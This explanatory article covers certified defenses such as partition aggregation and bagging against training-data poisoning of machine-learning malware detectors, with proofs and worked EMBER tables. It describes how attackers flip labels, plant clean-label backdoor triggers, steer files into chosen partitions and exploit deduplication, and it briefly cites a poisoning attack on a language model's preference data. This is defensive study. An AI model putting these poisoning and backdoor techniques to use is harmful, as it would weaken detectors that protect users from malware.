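# Certified and partition-based defenses against training-data poisoning in malware detectors

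## What would a guarantee against poisoning promise a malware detector?

A certified defense against data poisoning is a method of training a machine-learning model that comes with a mathematical proof about individual verdicts. The proof shows that a verdict would stay the same if an attacker had added, removed, altered or mislabelled up to a stated number of training examples. The main defenses of this kind train many models on small or separate parts of the data and take a vote among them.

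Many malware detectors now learn from examples to tell malicious files from benign ones. Strangers, including some people who write malware, supply a large part of those examples, so such a proof would be useful.

### How a detector learns

A static detector classifies a file without running it, while a dynamic detector runs the file in a virtual machine and records its behaviour. No static method can be right about every program, because the general problem is undecidable. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, still call static detection an important layer of protection because, when it works, it stops a malicious file before it runs.

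*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual training pipeline. A security company needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and it has particular trouble covering the variety of harmless software, which includes custom programs, old versions and the output of different compilers. So it acquires files from threat-intelligence platforms such as VirusTotal, where any user can upload a file and have about 70 antivirus products scan it. It may also add a small collection of its own vetted files.

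The scans also supply the labels. For EMBER, their public dataset of features from Windows programs, Anderson and Roth labeled a file malicious if more than 40 products reported it and benign if none did. They concede that this makes the dataset relatively easy because it excludes the doubtful cases. For *EMBER2024*, a successor with 3.2 million files, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) labeled a file malicious if at least five products with no known business ties to one another detected it. They labeled a file benign only if no product detected it in a new scan at least 30 days after its first upload.

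Software then turns each file into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. For a Windows program, these numbers describe the file's size, its header fields, the functions it imports from the operating system, the size and randomness of its sections, how often each byte value occurs, and simple statistics about the text inside it. The number of imported functions varies between programs, so the EMBER code hashes their names into 1,024 slots. The whole vector in the first EMBER release has 2,351 entries.

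The last step fits a model to the vectors and labels. Anderson and Roth used boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones; Severi and colleagues also trained a neural network. Either model gives each file a score, and the detector flags files whose score exceeds a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of benign files it flags, and the detection rate is the share of malware it flags. Anderson and Roth's trees detected about 93% of the malware when the threshold kept the false-positive rate under 0.1%, and over 98% when the limit was 1%. The test set had 100,000 benign files, so these limits correspond to roughly 100 and 1,000 false alarms.

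A vendor cannot do this just once, because malware changes and a detector gets worse at recognising files newer than its training data, a problem known as concept drift. The vendor corrects for this by retraining the detector, and every round brings in new files from the feeds.

EMBER has two early releases that are easy to confuse. The 2018 paper describes features from 1.1 million files scanned in or before 2017. Elastic, the company that maintained the dataset, later released features from 1 million files scanned in or before 2018, which its researchers chose to be harder for models to classify. This later release has 200,000 test examples and, according to *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (2021), 600,000 labelled and 200,000 unlabelled training examples. Elastic archived the code in April 2026, but *Building an Adversarial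 Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) still relies on a classifier trained on the later release.

### Where an attacker can enter

Anyone who can upload a file to a public feed can try to place it in a training set. AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, records a case on VirusTotal in which someone used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to produce many variants of a ransomware file. Some of the variants would not run but were still counted as part of the same ransomware family, so a detector trained on that feed would have learned partly from programs that could not do any harm.

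Suppose a vendor's detector flags a criminal's ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's documents and demands payment. The criminal could leave the training data alone and alter the ransomware until the detector classifies it as benign, for example by appending long stretches of text from an ordinary program. This attack, called evasion, exploits errors the model already makes, so a proof about the training data does not stop it.

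Poisoning begins earlier, before the vendor's next round of training. In label flipping, the criminal gets near-copies of the ransomware into the training set under the label "benign", and the new detector learns to treat the ransomware as benign. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), considers this effective for anyone who controls the labels. The criminal does not control the antivirus engines, but can sometimes produce malware that they don't yet detect. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal detected at first. A vendor who applied the zero-detections rule on the day of upload would have labelled all of them benign. This is a good reason to wait 30 days and scan again.

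A clean-label attack uses only correctly labeled files. The criminal uploads harmless programs that share features the detector relies on with the ransomware, such as imports of the same functions. The antivirus engines correctly label these programs benign, but retraining on them may shift the detector's decision boundary far enough that it classifies the ransomware as benign too. NIST gives malware feeds as its example of a setting where this threat is realistic, because outsiders submit the files and antivirus software assigns the labels.

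If the criminal then releases the ransomware unchanged, the attack is trigger-less, whether the poisoned samples had false labels or true ones. In a backdoor attack, the criminal changes the ransomware as well. The criminal picks a trigger, perhaps an unusual combination of header values, writes it into harmless programs and uploads those. The detector learns to associate the trigger with benign software. The criminal then writes the same trigger into the ransomware and can reuse it in future ransomware. Severi and colleagues argue that backdoor attackers in this field have almost no choice but to use clean labels, since flipping labels would require control of the labelling. They add that a backdoor takes more work at the outset than evasion, but one trigger can disguise many different malware files.

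### What a certificate states

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, treat training and prediction as a single procedure. Write A(D, x) for the verdict on file x after training on dataset D, and S(D, r) for the collection of all training sets that differ from D by at most r changes. A certificate of size r for x is a proof that

A(D′, x) = A(D, x) for every D′ in S(D, r).

A guarantee against trigger-less poisoning covers only the original file x. Against a backdoor attack, the proof must also cover every altered file x′ that the attacker could make from x, which is much harder. Methods also differ in what they count as a change to the training data. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker alter existing samples, while more general certificates also allow additions and removals. If a method counts only additions and removals, replacing one sample counts as two changes.

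The definition also applies when the starting dataset is already poisoned, as Zhang and colleagues note, which matters because no vendor can be sure of having a clean one. Suppose the vendor collected dataset D, and up to r of its samples are poisoned. Then the clean dataset lies somewhere in S(D, r), and the certificate establishes that training on it would have given the same verdict. The vendor does not need to know which samples are poisoned, or whether any are.

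Nobody can establish this guarantee by testing every possible training set. For a dataset of 1,000 samples and r = 10, Zhang and colleagues put the number of possible training sets above 10³⁰. Even r = 1 is impractical for a detector of realistic size. Anderson and Roth needed three hours to train their trees on 600,000 labelled files, so retraining once for each file an attacker might have removed would take about 200 years, without counting the files an attacker might have added. A usable certificate therefore has to come from the structure of the training method.

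The certified radius of x is the largest r for which the method provides a proof. It is a lower limit, because the verdict may survive more poisoning than the method can prove. Papers often report it as a share of the training set, so a radius of 600 samples on EMBER is a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

A toy test set of ten files shows how these radii turn into a score for a whole detector.

| File | Truth | Verdict | Certified radius |
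|---|---|---|---|
| A | malware | malware | 9 |
| B | malware | malware | 6 |
| C | malware | malware | 3 |
| D | malware | malware | 0 |
| E | malware | benign | 7 |
| F | benign | benign | 12 |
| G | benign | benign | 5 |
| H | benign | benign | 2 |
| I | benign | benign | 1 |
| J | benign | malware | 0 |

The detector classifies eight of the ten files correctly, so its ordinary accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test files that have a correct verdict and a certified radius of at least r. At r = 3, files A, B, C, F and G qualify, so certified accuracy is 50%. It falls to 40% at r = 5, and at r = 10 only F qualifies. However an attacker uses three poisoned samples, the detector will still classify at least those five files correctly. It may well do better, because the attacker must use the same poisoned training set against all ten files, while each file's radius assumes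 an attacker who targets only that file.

An operator can also require a minimum radius and have the detector abstain, giving no verdict, when it cannot certify that radius. With a minimum of three, the detector abstains on D, H, I and J. Abstention removes the false alarm on J, but the operator must still decide whether to let the four files run. Allowing all four lets in D, which is malware, while blocking them all also stops the harmless programs H, I and J.

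File E is malware, but the detector classifies it as benign with a certified radius of 7. This is possible because the definition of a certificate doesn't involve the true label. The certificate proves that the verdict is stable, whether or not it is correct. If it covers additions, it also applies to the vendor's own repairs, so adding seven correctly labelled relatives of E to the training set will not change the verdict. Certified accuracy excludes E, but only because the true labels of the test set are known. In use, the operator sees a benign verdict with a radius of 7 and has no sign that the verdict is wrong.

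### From filters to proofs

Vendors could instead try to remove poisoned samples before training. Some filters delete outliers, and others drop any sample whose inclusion lowers accuracy. NIST observes that such filters do better against attackers who control a large share of the data than against stealthy ones. It cites Severi and colleagues' finding that two filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, were ineffective against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. The trigger's design helps explain why. One of their strategies builds it using only feature values that already occur together in real benign programs, so hundreds or thousands of ordinary files may carry the same pattern.

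A filter that catches these attacks would give no assurance against new ones. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) explain in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that the space of possible attacks is close to limitless.

Their answer was to bound the damage from every attack at once, for a defender who removes outliers and then trains on what is left. Suppose there are n clean samples D_c, the attacker adds a set D_p of limited size, and F is the region that the filter lets through. The bound is

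M = max over D_p inside F of [ min over θ of (1/n) · L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters and L for its summed training loss. The reasoning is short. A model's loss on new data is close to its average loss on the clean training data. That average cannot exceed the figure with the poisoned samples' losses added in, since losses are never negative. So the worst poisoned set that passes the filter gives a ceiling. The ceiling is approximate and rests on two assumptions: the dataset is large enough for training and test loss to agree, and the filter does not discard clean samples that matter.

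On images of handwritten ones and sevens with 30% poisoned data added, this method bounded test error at 7% for an ideal filter that knows the true centre of each class. The same amount of poison drove the error to 40% against a real filter, which has to estimate the centres from data the attacker has already poisoned. On film reviews, which have many more irrelevant features, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23% even with the ideal filter.

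A limit on total error suits a defender who fears that an attacker will ruin the whole model. The criminal with the ransomware wants to avoid that, because a ruined detector attracts attention. Of the 6,787 malware families in EMBER2024, 3,124 have five files or fewer. A detector could classify every file in one of these small families as benign, and its average error would barely change. In this case, the vendor needs a guarantee for each individual file.

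Most of the later guarantees depend on voting, which was already in the literature. *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2011) proposed bagging, which trains each model on a random resample of the data and combines the models' verdicts. Biggio, Corona and colleagues regarded poisoned samples as a kind of outlier, whose influence bagging was known to reduce, and tested the method on a widely used spam filter and a web intrusion detector. They called the results preliminary but very promising, and offered no proof. From 2020 on, researchers proved guarantees for single predictions. Zhang and colleagues list the main lines of that work: one certifies bagging itself, another splits the training data into separate parts, and a third deals with decision trees directly.

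## How does splitting the training data limit a poisoned sample?

Deep partition aggregation (DPA) has the simplest of these proofs. The defender splits the training data into separate parts, trains one base model on each part, and takes a majority vote. A poisoned sample belongs to only one part, so it can change only one vote. Levine and Feizi (2020) developed DPA for image classifiers in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, but nothing in it is specific to images.

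### From files to votes

To split the training data into k parts, a vendor computes a hash of each file, which is a number that a fixed formula derives from the file's contents, and divides the hash by k. The remainder is the number of the file's part. Levine and Feizi used the sum of an image's pixel values as the hash. Malware researchers can use the SHA-256 hash that EMBER includes for every sample. Any formula will do if its result depends only on the file itself, because changes to the rest of the dataset then can't move the file to a different part.

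The vendor next trains a base model on each part. This training must be repeatable, so that the same set of files always produces the same model. Neural network training normally isn't, because the result depends on the order of the examples and on random choices made during training. Levine and Feizi therefore sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seed, the number from which the computer generates those choices. They gave each part a different seed because base models that shared one tended to make the same mistakes. In one test on handwritten digits with 3,000 parts, separate seeds raised the vote's accuracy from 91.6% to 93.9%, even though the individual base models were slightly less accurate.

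To classify a new file, the vendor runs all k base models on it and counts the votes. Ties need a fixed rule, and Levine and Feizi give them to the lower-numbered label. EMBER codes benign files as 0 and malware as 1, according to *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning*, so a tied vote means benign.

### The proof

Let a be the number of votes for the winning verdict and b the number for the other one. Let t be 1 if the losing verdict would win a tie, and 0 if it would not. The certified radius is

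r = ⌊(a − b − t) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

To see why, suppose an attacker adds or removes r samples in total. Each sample belongs to exactly one part, so at least k − r parts contain the same files as before. Because training is repeatable, those parts produce the same base models, which cast the same votes on file x. At most r votes can differ. The worst case for the winner is that all r votes move to its rival, which leaves a − r against b + r. The verdict survives this if

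a − r ≥ b + r + t.

Rearranging gives r ≤ (a − b − t) / 2, and the largest whole number that satisfies this is the radius.

For example, suppose a detector has ten parts, and a file gets seven votes for malware and three for benign. Benign wins ties, so t = 1 and the radius is 1.5 rounded down, or 1. One poisoned sample can reduce the vote to 6–4 at worst. Two could make it 5–5, and the detector would label the file benign. If the seven votes had been for benign, the radius would have been 2, because a benign verdict survives a tie. With more than two labels, the vendor does the same calculation for each rival label and takes the smallest result.

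The argument holds regardless of how the base models learn, what the poisoned samples contain or whether their labels are correct, so it covers both label-flipping and clean-label attacks. It assumes the attacker does not change the test input x, so it applies only to trigger-less attacks.

The certificate is also pessimistic, since it treats a single poisoned sample as enough to reverse a base model's verdict on x. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that one sample often is not enough. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a language-model experiment that suggests how large the gap between certified and actual robustness can be. Researchers manipulated 10% of the preference data used to tune a small model. An injection attack with Starbucks as its target succeeded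 24.3% of the time against a single model, but 1.6% of the time against a vote of 20 models trained on separate parts of the data. A vote of 20 can never certify against more than ten poisoned samples, so the certificate gave no guarantee here. The attack came from earlier work, however, and an attacker who planned for the vote might do better.

Several later methods use the same basic idea but aim for larger certified radii. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes finite aggregation, and *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-round vote.

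### When only the labels can change

Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised DPA (SS-DPA) is designed for attackers who can change labels but not files. Each base model can learn from all the training files without their labels, but it uses only the labels from its own part. In practice, the vendor uses the unlabelled files once to learn general features that all the base models share, so each base model then needs only a few labels.

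SS-DPA also assigns files to parts differently. The vendor sorts all the files by content and assigns them to the parts in turn. The sorting doesn't use the labels, so flipping one label affects only one part. The same proof then applies, with r counting flipped labels. This method also makes the parts equal in size, whereas hashing leaves some parts short of data. On handwritten digits with 3,000 parts, at least half of the test images had a correct verdict and a radius of 645 flipped labels, compared with 606 with hashing.

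The shared features matter much more on harder images. CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and splitting it into 1,000 parts leaves only 50 photographs in each. Base models that learned only from their 50 photographs were right 23% of the time, compared with 76% when they also used shared features. With shared features, at least half of the test images were classified correctly and would still be if 392 training labels were flipped.

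Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case, with a single label in each part, on images of ones and sevens. They sorted the images into two clusters without using labels, and the vote decided which cluster held which digit. Certified accuracy was 95.5% against 5,952 flipped labels, or 45.8% of the training set. This worked because ones and sevens form two clear groups. Malware comes in thousands of families and benign software is at least as varied, so a vendor should not expect similar results.

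SS-DPA is a poor fit for a public malware feed because it does not allow for added files. A criminal could add one by uploading undetected ransomware and waiting for it to be labeled "benign". The new file would shift the position of every later file in the sorted list, and all the base models would learn from it. The method suits a vendor who has a fixed, trusted collection of files and doubts only the labels.

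### Additions, removals and modifications

DPA's radius counts additions and removals, and *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) uses the same rule. A modified sample therefore counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, and its new hash may put it in a different part. If it moves from part 17 to part 2,204, one base model loses a training example and another gains one, so both votes may change. A flipped label also counts as two changes under the general theorem, but if the hash ignores the label, the file stays in its part and only one vote can change.

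Readers comparing papers need to know which count each one uses. Zhang and colleagues measure an attack's size in modified samples, so they require a radius twice that number.

Additions are the more natural unit for measuring an attack by a criminal who uploads files to a public feed, because the criminal usually can't alter other people's files in the vendor's storage. Someone who writes a trigger into a harmless program and uploads the result has added one sample and left the original in place. Uploading the same file a hundred times achieves no more than uploading it once, because all the copies have the same hash and land in the same part. Modifications better describe an attacker with access to stored data, or an experiment in which the training set must stay the same size.

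### A detector with 3,000 parts

When Zhang and colleagues tested DPA, they split the 600,000 labelled training samples of the later EMBER release into 3,000 parts, leaving an average of 200 files for each base model. The votes for the two verdicts add up to 3,000, so a benign verdict needs 1,500 + r votes for a radius of r. A malware verdict needs one more vote because ties go to benign.

| Attack to withstand | Poisoned samples | Votes at risk | Votes needed for benign | Votes needed for malware |
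|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% added | 60 | 60 | 1,560 | 1,561 |
| 0.01% modified | 60 | 120 | 1,620 | 1,621 |
| 0.1% added | 600 | 600 | 2,100 | 2,101 |
| 0.1% modified | 600 | 1,200 | 2,700 | 2,701 |
| 0.125% modified | 750 | 1,500 | 3,000 | impossible |
| 0.25% added | 1,500 | 1,500 | 3,000 | impossible |

Even a unanimous vote can certify a verdict against at most 1,500 additions (0.25% of the training set) or 750 modifications (0.125%). Most files will not get a unanimous vote. If 80% of the base models detect a piece of ransomware, the vote is 2,400 to 600, and the verdict can withstand 899 additions (0.15%) or 449 modifications (0.07%). To certify it against modification of 0.1% of the training set, the vendor needs 90% of the base models to detect the ransomware, although each was trained on only 200 of the 600,000 files.

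As a share of the training set, the ceiling depends only on the size of the parts. With k parts of s files each, it is k/2 out of k × s, or 1/(2s), so more data does not raise the share by itself. Suppose a vendor trained on 3.2 million files, roughly the number that Joyce and colleagues collected for EMBER2024. Parts of 200 files would give 16,000 base models and a ceiling of 8,000 additions, which is still 0.25%. If the vendor kept 3,000 parts instead, each base model would train on over 1,000 files, but the ceiling would stay at 1,500 additions, less than 0.05% of the training set. The absolute number may matter more than the share, though, since a criminal has to produce and upload each file.

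### Can an attacker exploit the hash?

Anyone can compute a SHA-256 hash, so an attacker can choose which part a file lands in. Programs often still run with extra bytes at the end, so the attacker can append a few meaningless bytes, compute the new hash, and repeat until the remainder matches the chosen part. With 3,000 parts, this takes about 3,000 attempts on average, which a computer can do quickly.

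Wang and Feizi explain that an attacker who chooses the hashes of poisoned files gains nothing against the certificate. The proof already allows for the worst case, in which every poisoned sample lands in a different part and every affected base model switches its vote from the winner to the rival. Choosing hashes may help an attacker reach this case, but it cannot produce a worse one, because each file still belongs to only one part.

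In attacks that go beyond the certificate, an attacker can benefit from controlling which part each poisoned file lands in. If 1,500 poisoned files land at random, many will share a part, so they will reach only about 1,180 of the 3,000 parts. An attacker who chooses the files' hashes can reach 1,500. If one bad file is too weak to change a base model's vote, the attacker can also put several in the same part. Wang and Feizi describe a hash with random weights, and a vendor who kept such weights secret would make this placement harder, though the certified radius would stay the same.

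### The price of more parts

Splitting the data into more parts raises the ceiling but leaves each base model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. In the table, the median radius is the number of additions or removals at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of base models | Accuracy of the vote | Highest possible radius | Median radius |
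|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 600 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 1,500 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 25 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 125 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | 500 | none |

On the digits, increasing the number of parts from 1,200 to 3,000 multiplied the maximum possible radius by 2.5 but raised the median radius by only 14%. On the photographs, more parts reduced both accuracy and the median radius. With 1,000 parts, the vote was wrong on more than half of the test images, so the median radius was undefined.

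The MNIST result could make a vendor too optimistic about malware detection. Base models that were right only half of the time produced a vote that was right 93% of the time, but their wrong votes were spread over nine other digits, so the correct digit could win easily with half of the votes. A malware detector has only two verdicts, so every wrong vote for a file goes to the same wrong verdict. Base models with 50% accuracy on a balanced set of malware and benign files would be no better than random guessing.

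The same limit applies in other fields. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) concerns models that classify items partly by the links between them. On one dataset, simply splitting the links into more than about 30 parts made the vote less accurate than a model that ignored the links.

Finding base models that learn from fewer examples may be the only way around this trade-off. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned samples any defense can withstand is limited by the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean samples needed to learn the right answer. If this is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, though that factor can still matter a great deal to a vendor whose ceiling is 0.25%.

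Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Levine and Feizi trained each of their 3,000 MNIST models in about 0.27 minutes, which adds up to 13.5 hours on a single graphics processor, and a vendor can train the models in parallel. But every verdict requires running all 3,000 models.

### Pipeline steps that void the guarantee

The proof requires that each file be assigned to a part based on that file alone, and that each base model depend only on its own part. Ordinary malware pipelines can break both conditions, often before training starts.

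The first condition fails if the vendor assigns files by row number or order of arrival. One new file at the top of the list would push every other file into the next part, so a single upload could change all 3,000 base models. Shuffling the list with a fixed seed does not solve this, because one extra file can change the whole shuffle.

The second condition fails whenever the vendor calculates something from the pooled data and uses it in every part. This is an easy mistake to make with feature scaling. Neural networks learn better when all features have similar ranges, and *Machine Learning for Detecting Malware in PE Files* (2022) applies scaling to all its EMBER models for this reason. Suppose the vendor divides each file size by the largest one in the dataset. An attacker who uploads one enormous file then shrinks that feature for every other file in every part. Levine and Feizi found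 a similar error in the image-classification code they adapted, which calculated its scaling constants from the whole training set even when it trained on a small subset. They corrected it by calculating the constants separately for each part.

Feature selection creates the same problem. Malware files have many features, and vendors may keep only the most informative ones. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked this step in a detector for malicious PDF files. Adding less than 5% poisoned samples made LASSO, a popular selection method, choose features almost at random. Five percent is 20 times the ceiling in the EMBER example, so the experiment does not show that a handful of files would be enough. But if all the base models use the same selected features, the proof no longer rules out that a handful could be enough.

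Building a vocabulary, such as a list of the 10,000 most common function names in the training set, is a form of feature selection and has the same fault. EMBER's standard features avoid it because they hash each file's imported functions into a fixed number of slots without using data from other files.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated or very similar files, can do more damage than any of these steps. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) found that deduplicating data before training completely invalidated differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one training record can influence a model. The guarantee failed because whether one sample stays in the dataset depends on which others are there. In one attack, they created a group of images that were all similar to a target image but not to each other, so the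 target's presence determined whether the filter removed images from the group.

An attacker could use this arrangement to attack DPA. Suppose the vendor deletes every file that has a near-duplicate, and the dataset contains 50 ransomware samples that are not quite similar enough to trigger this rule. The attacker uploads one file that is close to all 50, and the vendor's software deletes them all. This counts as one addition in the proof, but up to 50 base models have lost a training example. Filters that search the pooled data for outliers or suspected poison create similar dependencies between files, so running one before DPA as an extra precaution may void the certificate.

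Tuning is easier to overlook. If the vendor uses pooled data to choose the learning rate, the number of trees or the number of parts, one poisoned sample could change that choice and therefore every base model. Labels may also be a weak point if they come from antivirus products that retrain on the same public uploads. A poisoned file could then alter those products' verdicts on other files, changing labels in many parts at once.

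None of these mistakes causes an error message. The votes still produce a number, but that number is no longer a certified radius.

The vendor can avoid most of them by carrying out each step separately within each part, after hashing, but 200 files are few for choosing features or estimating averages. The vendor can also make these choices in advance, using older data that the attacker could not have touched. Steps that process each file in isolation are always safe, and may help small parts in particular. Levine and Feizi adjusted the contrast of each image in a traffic-sign dataset, which raised accuracy with 50 parts from 89.2% to 91.8% and the median radius from 20 to 23.

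A vendor who processes the pooled data could instead try to account for the dependencies. *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024) does this for differential privacy and shows that analyzing the whole pipeline can preserve much of the guarantee. The equivalent for DPA would be to limit how many other files a single upload can affect. If adding one file could never cause deduplication to remove more than ten others, each addition could change at most 11 votes. The largest radius for a malware verdict in the EMBER example would then fall from 1,499 to 136.

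## How does random subsampling (bagging) give a guarantee?

Bagging relies on chance to limit the influence of poisoned files, whereas DPA uses a fixed rule that sends each file to only one base model. In bagging, the vendor trains each base model on a small random sample of the training data, called a bag. If poisoned files are rare, most bags will contain none of them. Jia, Cao and Gong (2021) derived a certificate from this observation in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*.

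### From clean bags to a certificate

Let n be the size of the training set and let k now be the bag size. The vendor fills a bag by drawing k samples at random with replacement, so the same sample can appear twice. Suppose an attacker has modified r of the n samples. A single draw misses all of them with probability 1 − r/n, so the whole bag misses them with probability

q = (1 − r/n)^k.

Let p be the probability that a base model trained on a random bag of original data votes for the winning verdict on file x. To see how far poisoning can lower p, imagine drawing the same row numbers from the original dataset and from the poisoned one. With probability q, the attacker has modified none of those rows. The two bags are then identical, and so are the chances of each vote. In the worst case, every other bag switches from the winner to its rival. The winner's probability after poisoning is therefore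 at least p − (1 − q), and with two verdicts it still wins if this exceeds one half:

p > 1.5 − q.

The argument works for any learning method. Unlike DPA, it doesn't need repeatable training, because p can average over random choices made during training as well as over bags. The order of the dataset doesn't matter, so adding a file at the top of the list does no more harm than adding it anywhere else. But each base model must depend only on its own bag, so scaling features or removing duplicates using the pooled data voids this certificate too.

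Jia and colleagues prove a more general condition that covers additions and removals. If n′ is the size of the poisoned dataset, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the winning verdict and the runner-up, the verdict holds if

(n′/n)^k − 2 · ((max(n, n′) − r)/n)^k + 1 < p₁ − p₂

for every n′ from n − r to n + r. (The full theorem also has a rounding term, which is negligible here.) If the attacker only modifies samples, n′ = n and the left side becomes 2 − 2q. With two verdicts, p₁ = p and p₂ = 1 − p, so the condition reduces to p > 1.5 − q, as above.

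Direct calculation also confirms the theorem's other two cases. If the attacker only removes r samples, a bag from the smaller dataset is a bag from the original that avoids those samples. An original bag avoids them with probability q, so it both avoids them and votes for the winner with probability at least p − (1 − q). Dividing by q shows that the winner's new probability is at least (p − (1 − q))/q, which exceeds one half if p > 1 − q/2. If the attacker only adds r samples, a new bag avoids them all with probability (n/(n + r))^k, and is then an ordinary bag from the original data. The verdict therefore holds if p > (1 + r/n)^k / 2.

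### A detector with bags of 300

Zhang and colleagues tested bagging on EMBER's 600,000 labelled samples, using bags of 300. The table shows the value that p must exceed at four poisoning rates.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned samples | Bags with no modified sample (q) | p needed if modified | p needed if added | p needed if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 300 | 86.1% | 63.9% | 58.1% | 57.0% |
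| 0.10% | 600 | 74.1% | 75.9% | 67.5% | 63.0% |
| 0.15% | 900 | 63.7% | 86.3% | 78.4% | 68.1% |
| 0.20% | 1,200 | 54.8% | 95.2% | 91.1% | 72.6% |

Even if every possible bag gives the same verdict, the guarantee holds only if q is above one half. This limits the poisoning rate to 1 − 2^(−1/k), or about ln 2 / k. For bags of 300 samples, the limit is 0.23%, or 1,384 modified samples. The limit for added samples is almost the same, at 1,387. Removals have no such limit, because if every bag drawn from the original data gives the same verdict, so does every bag drawn from the remaining data.

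Modification is the hardest of the three cases, and it also covers mixtures of them. Jia and colleagues count a removal paired with an addition as one modification, and in their experiments certified accuracy was the same against modifications as against any combination of changes. A vendor can therefore use p > 1.5 − q without knowing which kind of change an attacker will make.

This is an advantage over DPA, where a modified sample can move to a different part and change two votes. Suppose 90% of the base models detect a piece of ransomware. With 3,000 parts of 200 files each, DPA certifies the verdict against 1,199 additions or 599 modifications. If p is 90%, bagging with bags of 300 files certifies it against 1,176 additions or 1,020 modifications, and each base model trains on 50% more files.

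For equal amounts of data per base model, bagging's ceiling against additions is about ln 2 / k, or 0.69/k, compared with 0.5/k for DPA. Part of the difference arises because some bags contain two or three poisoned samples, and the attacker gains no extra votes from the second and third. In DPA's worst case, every poisoned sample lands in a different part.

The guarantee requires small bags. Ordinary bagging, including the kind used in random forests, usually draws as many samples as the dataset contains. One modified sample then enters about 63% of the bags, so q falls to 37% and no vote can certify the verdict against that one change. Smaller bags can certify against more modified samples but make the base models less accurate, and DPA has the same trade-off in its number of parts. On MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits, Jia and colleagues used bags of 100 and reported a certified accuracy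 of 91.1% against 100 poisoned samples.

The certificate is the strongest possible without further assumptions about the learning method. Jia and colleagues prove this by constructing a worst-case learner that votes against the winning class whenever its bag contains a poisoned sample. Real learners are far less sensitive to poisoned samples, so this certificate is pessimistic, as DPA's is.

### Estimating the vote from 1,000 models

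The vendor cannot calculate p exactly because, with 600,000 samples and bags of 300, the number of possible bags has more than 1,700 digits. Instead, the vendor trains some base models, typically 1,000, and uses their votes as a sample from the ideal vote over all bags.

A sample can mislead. If 900 of the 1,000 models detect the ransomware, the true p could be 88% or 91%. So Jia and colleagues replace p with a lower confidence bound, using the Clopper–Pearson method. It finds the smallest p that could plausibly have produced so many votes. In symbols, if N₁ of N models vote for the winner, the bound is

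p_low = the β-quantile of the Beta(N₁, N − N₁ + 1) distribution,

where β is the accepted risk that the true p is lower. The vendor puts p_low into the certificate in place of p, and abstains if p_low is not above one half.

The choice of β depends on how many files the vendor wants to certify. If the vendor accepted a 0.1% risk for each of EMBER's 200,000 test files, up to 200 certificates might be wrong on average. Training 1,000 new models for every file would take far too much computation, so Jia and colleagues use the same models for all the files and divide the risk among them, which is called the Bonferroni correction. They set β = α/(2T), where α is the overall risk, 2 is the number of verdicts and T is the number of files. With α = 0.1% and T = 200,000, β is 2.5 in a billion, and the chance that at least one certificate is wrong is at most 0.1%.

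Such a strict standard has a noticeable cost. These are the votes a file needs out of 1,000, with bags of 300:

| Modified samples | p needed in theory | Votes needed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 63.9% | 727 |
| 0.10% | 75.9% | 836 |
| 0.15% | 86.3% | 923 |
| 0.20% | 95.2% | 987 |

The ransomware with 900 votes has a p_low of about 83.5%, so its certified radius is about 815 modifications instead of 1,020. A unanimous vote gives a p_low of 98.0% and a radius of 1,307 instead of 1,384. Training 10,000 models would raise the unanimous radius to 1,376. The vendor must abstain on any file where fewer than about 590 models agree.

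A thousand bags of 300 also leave about 61% of the training samples unused, since each sample appears in only half a bag on average. The certificate accounts for this, but the vendor has paid to collect and label files that no model is trained on.

### Scanning millions of files

The correction requires the vendor to fix T in advance, but a commercial detector keeps receiving new files and will eventually make more than T predictions. Zhang and colleagues list as a limitation that probabilistic methods, including their own, require the vendor to retrain the models after a set number of predictions, whereas a deterministic method such as DPA can use the same models indefinitely.

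In practice, the vendor can choose a very large T. The strictness of the bound grows only with the logarithm of T, so raising T from 200,000 files to a billion lowers the radius of a unanimous verdict only from 1,307 to 1,276. For its verdict to be certified against 0.15% modified samples, a file would need about 935 votes instead of 923. A vendor who retrains regularly to keep up with new malware may never reach the limit.

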